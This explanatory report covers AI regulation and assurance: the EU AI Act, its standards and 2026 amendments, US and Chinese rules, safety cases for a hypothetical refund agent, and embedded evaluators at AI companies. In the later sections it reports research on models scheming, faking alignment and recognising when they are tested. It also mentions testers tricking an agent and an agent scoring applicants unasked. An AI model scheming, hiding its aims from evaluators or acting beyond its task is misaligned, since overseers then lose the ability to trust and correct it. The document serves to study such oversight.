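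The vendor of the ranking tool has to meet Articles 9 to 15 and assess its own compliance. Among the eight listed areas, only biometrics can require an outside assessor. The vendor signs a declaration that the tool complies, attaches the CE mark and registers the tool before selling it. Afterwards it has to monitor the tool in use and report serious incidents.

The employer must also put competent people in charge of oversight and tell applicants that it uses the system. A rejected applicant can demand an explanation of the system's role in the decision. A public employer must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, but most private employers need not.

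### Standards and who settles the values

The Act offers harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, so that providers don't have to guess what a regulator will accept as adequate testing for bias. A provider that follows one has a presumption of conformity, so an authority that disagrees has to show that the system falls short of the law. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards through a joint committee of experts.

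Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) objects that private organisations are writing rules with legal status, with little transparency, and that companies outnumber independent experts and civil society. Euronews (2025) reports the campaign group's figures for national bodies working on AI standards, where corporate interests supplied 56% of the experts in France, 50% in Britain and 58% in the Netherlands. A trade union and a software company could reasonably disagree about how much bias testing is enough and how much risk may remain, and the union may have no representative when these questions are decided.

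Defenders reply that standards are voluntary and that no parliament could write test procedures or keep them current. The EU has regulated lifts and toys through standards for decades. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission will review the substance of each standard and cite only those that accurately reflect the law. The EU's Court of Justice added a safeguard in 2024 by ruling, in a case about toy standards, that the public has an interest in reading harmonised standards for free.

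The review can catch a standard that contradicts the Act, but it is a weak check where the Act only says "acceptable", because there is little to compare the standard with. The committee has two options, and neither satisfies the critics. It can set a number, which means making the value judgement itself, or it can ask providers only to choose a number and write it down, which returns the judgement to them. The draft on risk management, published by iTeh Standards, seems closer to the second option, since it lets providers grade severity without numbers.

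A non-governmental organisation complained about the process in July 2025. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints against EU institutions, closed the case on 25 November and found no maladministration, noting that the Commission had taken concrete steps. But she still wants more openness, according to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published two days later.

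The standards are also very late. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an emergency procedure that skips the final vote if national members respond well to a draft. Comments on the draft then wait for the next version, so outsiders have less influence over the first.

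Only one standard had completed the process by then. It covers quality management and took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The standard addresses how the provider runs its organisation, which Article 17 regulates, so the vendor could earn a presumption of conformity for its management procedures but not yet for the tool.

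### The amendments of 2026

With the standards missing and many countries yet to appoint regulators, the EU postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list, including hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Parliament approved the change on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and national governments approved it on 29 June (Pala, 2026).

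Not every change loosened the law. Besides the new ban on sexual images, the amendments let deployers, and providers of systems that aren't high-risk, use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias. They must meet the same strict conditions that already applied to providers of high-risk systems. An employer could now test its own ranking tool this way, but the new article doesn't require it to.

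One side criticizes the exemption for systems already on sale. The duties do not apply to a listed system that came on the market before December 2027 unless its design changes significantly, and the vendor can keep selling new copies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, saying that a hiring system launched before the deadline might stay outside the Act indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the Parliament, called this a loophole and an incentive to rush risky systems out.

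The incentive may be weaker for tools that run on language models. To keep the exemption, a vendor would have to leave its design as it was in 2027 while its competitors moved to better models every few months. Such vendors will care a great deal about whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change. The exemption is most valuable for older kinds of software that can run unchanged for ten years, and such systems already make many decisions about credit and benefits.

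The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), by contrast, complains of overregulation. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, she calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels has only gained time. She is largely right about the hiring tool, whose provider faces almost the same duties as before. Her complaint is compatible with Lagodinsky's, since the same rule can burden newcomers and be irrelevant to companies that entered the market early.

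### Rules for models, and the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models because people can use them for almost anything, which makes purpose a poor basis for regulating them. All providers of these models have to document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold that most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not reach. A provider can try to rebut this presumption, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users.

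Providers of these models have to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Here too the Act gives few details. The Commission has not asked for any standards on general-purpose models. Instead, it points providers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote with input from nearly 1,000 participants and completed in July 2025.

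The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it agrees to work through a cycle before each major release:

- Identify systemic risks, always including four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
- Write scenarios for how each could lead to harm, test the model and estimate likelihood and severity.
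- Compare the result with criteria fixed in advance, and add safeguards or hold the model back if the risk isn't acceptable.
- Send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision.

Outside evaluators must take part, unless the model is similarly safe to one that has already passed or the company can't find anyone qualified. The company writes the acceptance criteria itself, as the vendor does under Article 9. Fixing them in advance at least stops it from changing them when a launch is near. The public sees little of this, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

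Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and demands that go beyond the Act. The main Chinese developers had not signed by early 2026. Companies that don't sign are still subject to the Act. Providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but signing it doesn't bring the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

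Model providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model, order a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The amendments also put the AI Office in charge of most systems that a developer builds on its own model, so the same regulator now supervises a company's model and its chatbot.

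### Treaties and laws elsewhere

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty binds states, not companies. A state must apply it to its public authorities and anyone acting for them, but may deal with private companies in other ways and exempt national security.

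The Council's method for assessing impacts, HUDERIA, is voluntary but more demanding than the treaty. Assessors analyse the context, consult the people affected, rate the possible harms and plan how to reduce them. They rate severity by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be reversed, and they also consider its probability. In the case of the housing office that sorted repair requests without telling its tenants, consulting them would have revealed the system. Article 9 of the AI Act does not require this consultation.

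California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires openness from developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and may not retaliate against staff who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require the remaining risk to be acceptable, so a company that follows a weak framework can still comply.

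The American federal government has no such statute, but it has intervened more forcefully than either. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement under which the government sees leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI restricted the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this is licensing in practice. Under a licensing statute, companies would at least know the criteria and be able to appeal. In November the administration was still declining to release information about how the arrangement works.

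*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes the three main proposals before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stricter state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, whereas Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act would station government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Under that rule, the wholesaler whose ordering system crashed could claim against the agent's developer without establishing who was to blame.

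China regulates one kind of service at a time. The World Internet Conference lists Chinese rules on generative AI (2023), on labelling AI-made content (2025), and on human-like companions and AI agents (both 2026). Under the 2023 rules, companies offering generative AI to the public must keep its output in line with "core socialist values", and those that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. An official technical document from 2024 sets numerical thresholds, which European law avoids. Reviewers put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. This gives companies a clear target, but the 90% figure combines political content with safety, so a model could fail every question about weapons and still pass if those questions made up less than a tenth of the test.

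| | What triggers the duties | Who decides whether the risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation | The developer, supervised by the AI Office |
| Council of Europe treaty | Use by public authorities; states choose how to cover others | Each state |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | The developer |
| US federal practice, 2026 | A government request | Officials, case by case |
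| China | Offering generative AI to the public | Regulators, partly by numerical tests |

### What 24 countries have in place

The World Internet Conference looked for evidence of such arrangements in 24 countries, 13 of them high-income. A team led by researchers in Beijing defined 22 indicators in six areas and divided each into yes-or-no questions that it could answer from public documents as of 31 August 2026. The answers place a country in one of five tiers on each indicator. On AI legislation, for example, a country with a binding rule reaches the third tier, and it reaches the second only if a regulator has also acted on a specific AI product. The top two tiers count as "relatively stable arrangements".

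| Area | Share of ratings in the top two tiers | Least common arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources to carry out policy (7 of 24 countries) |
| Monitoring and response | 44% | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
| International cooperation and capacity | 41% | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Reporting incidents and near misses (6) |
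| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Control over deployment (5) |
| Accountability | 27% | Rules for data, supply chains and open models (5) |

Sixteen of the 24 countries have stable arrangements for setting standards, but only six could reliably collect reports of an event like the Hugging Face break-in.

A strength of the method is that countries get more credit for action than for promises. But it records only whether an arrangement exists and has operated, and does not measure whether it prevents harm. A country that publishes little will also look unprepared. The conference rightly refuses to turn the results into a ranking.

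### Systems without an intended use

The AI Act works best when a vendor has to say what its product is for. Nobody can sell a hiring tool without advertising it for hiring. But if an employer pastes 1,000 CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best 100, applicants face the same risks as they would from a hiring tool, even though the developer never offered one. The stricter rules for models don't fill this gap because they focus on catastrophes.

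Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The employer could therefore be responsible for the documentation, bias testing and robustness of a model whose inner workings it has never seen. The same article requires the original provider to help with information and technical access, and this year's amendments specify what that help includes. But this requirement doesn't apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so one sentence in the terms of use would be enough to leave the employer without that help.

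Other parts of the Act already apply regardless of how the provider describes its system. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of software that makes a gas boiler more efficient, which counts as a safety component because its failure could cause an explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning, whatever the provider calls it. The new ban on sexual images goes further, covering any image generator for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", unless the provider has reasonable safeguards against them.

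Legislators could apply the same test to hiring, but it would work poorly there. Almost every use on the high-risk list is foreseeable for a general assistant, so its developer would have to prepare it for hiring, lending, policing and asylum decisions at once. A filter can also usually recognise the output that the ban covers, whereas a ranked list of names could be a job shortlist or a seating plan. A narrower duty, limited to what developers can control, could require them to detect requests to rank job applicants in bulk and either refuse them or pass them to a version that meets Articles 9 to 15.

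Even that duty would depend on someone making the request. An agent told only to fill a vacancy might score the applicants without being asked, and then neither its developer nor the employer would have intended a high-risk use.

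## How claims of trustworthiness are tested in practice

Regulating an AI agent by its intended purpose is hard when the agent starts scoring job applicants without being asked. People can still examine how it behaves and how its owner controls it, but companies use the same reassuring words to describe very different kinds of examination.

### Evaluation, audit, certification and assurance

A hypothetical online retailer uses an AI agent that answers customers and can issue refunds. If the retailer runs 3,000 test conversations to see how often the agent refunds money by mistake, that is an evaluation. An audit compares what an organisation does with criteria set beforehand, so an auditor might check whether staff review the refunds that company policy tells them to review. In certification, an independent body confirms in writing that a product, process or organisation meets a published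 standard. Assurance means giving other people good grounds to believe a claim about a system, and it can draw on evaluations, audits and certification.

Passing one kind of check is little evidence of passing another. A retailer's staff may follow its refund policy exactly, and so pass an audit, even though the policy is bad. Its AI agent may have done well in an evaluation, but the result may no longer apply if the retailer has since replaced the underlying model.

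### Checklists and management systems

In July 2020 the EU's expert group turned its seven requirements into the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a set of checklists that a company's own staff fill in. One question is whether the company has provided a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation. A company could truthfully answer yes even if the button is in an office that is empty at night.

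Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, object that self-assessments such as ALTAI are subjective. They propose treating the requirements and their components as a network and applying PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages, to see how trust spreads through it. This could show which answers matter most to the others, but it wouldn't correct false answers. ALTAI is useful to staff who hadn't considered questions such as who covers the night shift, but it gives customers and regulators almost no evidence that a system is trustworthy.

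The American NIST framework divides the work into four functions. For the retailer, "govern" means deciding who is responsible for the agent and who may switch it off. "Map" means working out what the agent is for and whom it could harm, such as customers who write in poor English. "Measure" covers the testing, and "manage" covers deciding which risks to deal with first and whether to run the agent at all. Governing continues throughout the other three. The framework is voluntary, and NIST doesn't certify anyone for following it.

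Companies can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. To qualify, a company needs an AI policy, risk assessments, assessments of how its systems affect people, internal audits and regular reviews by management. An outside certification body inspects all this, typically every three years with shorter visits in between. The certificate is therefore independently checked, but it covers the company's management and not its products. If a retailer's AI refund agent made a mistake in 5% of cases, and the retailer had recorded this, put somebody in charge of it and decided to accept it, the inspectors might not object. Anthropic has been certified since January 2025, which is evidence that it runs its AI work in an orderly way but hardly any evidence of what a given Claude model will do.

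RAi UK reports that compliance audits need money and expertise that smaller organisations often lack. A careful small firm may therefore have no certificate because it cannot afford an audit. RAi UK also reports that companies have taken up the available toolkits unevenly, and participants in its workshop worried that assessments would turn into "box-ticking".

### Experts who examine one system

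Z-Inspection, a process that the computer scientist Roberto Zicari and colleagues published in 2021, uses an outside team to assess a single AI system. The team, which may include doctors, lawyers, ethicists and engineers, first checks its members for conflicts of interest and agrees on the scope. It then works through scenarios of how people use the system, notes where values conflict, and relates each problem to the seven European requirements for trustworthy AI. Finally, it makes recommendations to the system's owner.

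One team reviewed software that listens to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. In earlier tests on recorded calls, the software had recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts recognised 93.1% of cases and those without alerts 90.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The reviewers were concerned, among other things, that dispatchers couldn't see why the software had raised an alert, and that it might work less well for callers who weren't native Danish speakers. An ISO inspector reading the operator's procedures would have had little reason to discover either problem. However, this kind of review is slow, and another team might notice other things. It also has no pass mark, so the owner can announce that the review took place and ignore its advice.

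### A safety case for the refund agent

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It demands more than the other tools because its author must make a claim that could turn out to be false and show why the evidence supports it. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. The method has since spread to aircraft, cars, hospitals and tall buildings.

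A testable claim about the refund agent is that it will cost the retailer no more than €50,000 a year in refunds the retailer doesn't owe. "The agent is safe" would be too vague to test.

The next part of the case is the context. The retailer receives 100,000 refund requests a year, averaging €50, and grants 60% of them. The agent runs on a specific model version. It can look up orders and return money to the card that paid, but it can't change the card. If the retailer changes any of this, it has to review the case again.

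The claim then divides into sub-claims, each with its evidence and any doubts raised about it. Safety engineers call these doubts "defeaters".

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Honest customers rarely get money by mistake | No mistaken refund in 3,000 conversations based on last year's requests | Customers may ask differently this year |
| People who try to trick the agent rarely succeed | Testers succeeded in 10 of 500 attempts | Fraudsters share tricks that work |
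| No refund exceeds €200, and no order gets two | The payment software refuses them, whatever the agent requests | An update could remove the limit |
| Staff will stop the agent if losses mount | In a drill, they switched it off within two hours | The drill was on a weekday |

The last part is the argument that these sub-claims together establish the main one. With no mistakes in 3,000 conversations, the 95% upper bound on the mistake rate is about one in 1,000, which means at most 100 mistaken refunds a year, or €5,000. If the retailer expects 1,000 attempts at trickery and 2% succeed, at up to €200 each, that adds up to €4,000. The total of €9,000 is far below €50,000.

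The sub-claim about trickery is the weakest. The 2% comes from testers who each invented their own tricks, whereas a fraudster who finds one that works can post it online. If 4,000 people used it over a weekend and half of them got €150 each, the retailer would lose €300,000. The staff responsible for stopping the agent have only practised on a weekday, so the sub-claim that they can limit the damage would fail at the same time.

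More testing of the same kind would help only a little, because a single undetected trick is enough to break the retailer's claim. The retailer can instead set a daily limit in the payment software, which would pass every further request to staff once the day's refunds reach €15,000. Since the retailer normally refunds about €8,000 a day, a popular trick would then cost it at most about €7,000 a day, and it could have nearly six such days a year without breaking its claim. The argument would depend much less on the judgement of a model that nobody can fully inspect, and more on a few lines of ordinary code. The drawback is that customers with genuine requests will have to wait in January, when many people return Christmas presents.

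The case also does not protect customers from wrongful refusals. An agent that refused everyone would meet the €50,000 claim. If the agent wrongly refuses 2% of the 60,000 requests it should grant, 1,200 customers a year lose out unless they can reach a person. That hazard needs its own claim and evidence, which the retailer has less reason to produce.

### The engineers' criticism

Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, and researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have published templates for them. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety-critical systems at the University of York, think most of this work uses the term but leaves out much of the method.

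They mainly object that frontier safety cases start too late. Developers mostly write them when a model is ready for release, to argue that tests have found no dangerous ability or behaviour. Engineers also test jet engines by firing birds into them, but that is one step among many, and an engine is safe because of decisions its designers made over years of development. A safety case in this tradition starts at the design stage and continues until the system is retired. For the refund agent, it would record why the designers never let the agent change a customer's card, a decision that probably prevents more fraud than any test detects.

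Critics of AI safety cases find faults in how AI researchers construct the arguments. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no argument for why those results would establish it. If AI developers don't use the methods of the nuclear and aviation industries, those industries' safety record is no reason to trust AI safety cases.

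A late or careless safety case can become "paper safety", a document that confirms what everyone already believed. In 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger that destroyed it and had left over 40% of the listed hazards open. Most of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. Older industries can write bad safety cases too, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that developers would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is meant to do this, by collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

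A stronger reply from defenders of the AI approach is that the engineers' methods assume people know how a system can fail, as designers of jet engines know about birds, ice and metal fatigue. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which hazardous events a frontier developer should list, and that many quantitative methods may struggle with frontier AI. Their example argument covers deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The break-in at Hugging Face fits neither category well.

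The reply is right that a developer can log hazards as they turn up, without knowing the full list in advance, but this answers only part of the criticism. The engineers' argument about how much risk may remain is weaker. They observe that any chance of human extinction would seem to make the severity infinite, and they suggest the "as low as reasonably practicable" rule that British nuclear regulators apply. But if the harm is infinite, no cost is disproportionate to reducing its probability, and the developer could never release anything. Somebody has to give the catastrophe a finite weight first, and safety engineering has no method for choosing it.

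A model's behaviour in tests is also a less reliable guide to its behaviour in use than an engine's. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, in which a training method cut a model's rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The study also found that the trained models more often recognised they were being tested, which accounts for some of the drop.

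### How far practice matches promise

Safety frameworks are the nearest thing to a public safety case that most AI companies have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. It used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. For each criterion, a company could score from 0%, if its framework never mentioned the subject, to 100%.

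Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best provision any competitor had adopted on each criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the gap is therefore not due to missing science.

The companies scored lowest on the questions that matter most to people outside them. Nearly every company scored 0% for seeking outside or public input on how much risk to accept. None stated its tolerance as a probability of a given harm. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but gave no probability of such harm at which it would stop. All twelve companies scored 0% for promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on who decides about a release and on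 what basis.

There are reasons for some caution about these scores. SaferAI, which developed the scheme behind the criteria, also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and have published the reasoning behind every score. Rankings also depend on the criteria chosen. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%), whereas the website AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

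More importantly, the scores measure what companies have written down, so a careful company that writes little scores lower than one that writes well and does nothing. Stelling and colleagues give the example of Elon Musk's xAI, which had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a report on them. An earlier draft of xAI's framework had included specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on tests of hacking skill. The final version, published in August, omitted those thresholds.

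Companies have kept other promises unevenly. Six that had promised at Seoul to publish a framework, including Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, had not done so when SaferAI made its assessment. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues examined how well 16 companies were keeping their voluntary commitments to the White House. Based on the companies' disclosures, OpenAI scored 83%, but the average was a little over half. On the promise to protect model weights from theft, 11 of the 16 scored zero. Companies may have good reasons to keep their security measures private, so a zero means that outsiders can't tell whether the weights are protected, which is still a failure because the promise was meant to reassure them.

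California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest companies the framework rules cover, which have revenue of $500 million. A framework that commits a company only to "consider" a pause is also hard to violate.

There is little evidence on whether codes and certificates change what people do, and it isn't encouraging. In a 2018 experiment, Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas from their field. Some participants were told to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, but their answers were no different from the others'. A single reading of a code may be too little to change anyone, and a code that a professional body enforced might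 do more.

Certificates can attract untrustworthy websites. The economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites that had bought a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of online trustworthiness, with sites that had not. Using independent ratings of practices such as spam and malicious downloads, he found that the certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. A dishonest site gains more from a seal than an honest one, and TRUSTe earned its money from the sites it certified.

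### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testing of frontier models began informally. METR ran early pilots with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies supplied computing credits for them, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. OpenAI writes in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4. In 2025 METR went further and reviewed an Anthropic risk report using unredacted documents and interviews with staff.

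Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model isn't enough. The July break-in, for example, happened long before any outsider would have received a finished model. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. In addition, models now often recognise tests.

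In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff an office, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. The METR staff still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute these in public without revealing what the company removed. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights.

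OpenAI followed on 16 November with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, bar OpenAI from redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are tighter. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes METR's and Goodfire's work.

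| Assessor and host | What it examines | What limits publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Redactions; remarks by staff need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
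| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Redactions; nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run | Redactions and possible delays |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Redactions and possible delays; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

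The restriction on internal models matters a lot for Transluce, because a model that only OpenAI's staff use could cause trouble before the public hears of it. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will see them.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who pointed out that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before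 any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

That is a fair reply for a first attempt, but employees with concerns are the ones who won't want the company present. Outsiders can still find problems. In October, a METR review found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents, and OpenAI let METR publish the review.

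The size of METR's team is also a problem. Anthropic compared the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Employee-level access also gives METR's team as much to read as an employee has, and the July break-in had already produced more records than METR's investigators could read themselves.

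### Who chooses and who pays

Financial ties can compromise an evaluator's independence, so Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators that hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, which pays only for computing, equipment and workspace. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which should make it easier for METR to stop working with a host company.

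Access can also make evaluators dependent on the companies they assess. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing report may lose its access, and without access it has little to publish. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) stresses that OpenAI often approves both the members of the teams and the staff they may speak to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements support much of the criticism. Screening assessors for security and conflicts of interest is reasonable when they will handle some of the industry's most valuable secrets, but it would be more reassuring if someone other than OpenAI did the screening.

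An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked can affect what they report. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories. Auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a common fund, and knew that somebody might repeat their measurements. They became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

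Governments could try the same for AI by charging developers a levy and letting a regulator assign the evaluators. Only a handful of organisations are qualified, so the assignment couldn't be very random, and each new evaluator would have to learn a company's systems from scratch. Repeated measurement would be harder to copy. Inspectors in Gujarat could return to the same chimney with the same instrument. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because the companies seldom make claims precise enough to check and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

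Apollo is trying to supply such claims through its work at OpenAI. It will test four, including that training did not reward models for subverting their overseers and that models have not attempted this during internal use. A finding that either claim is false could be quite definite. A second auditor could check the refund agent's results by rerunning the same 3,000 conversations. But if Apollo finds no sign of subversion, a second team would have no standard test for checking that finding.
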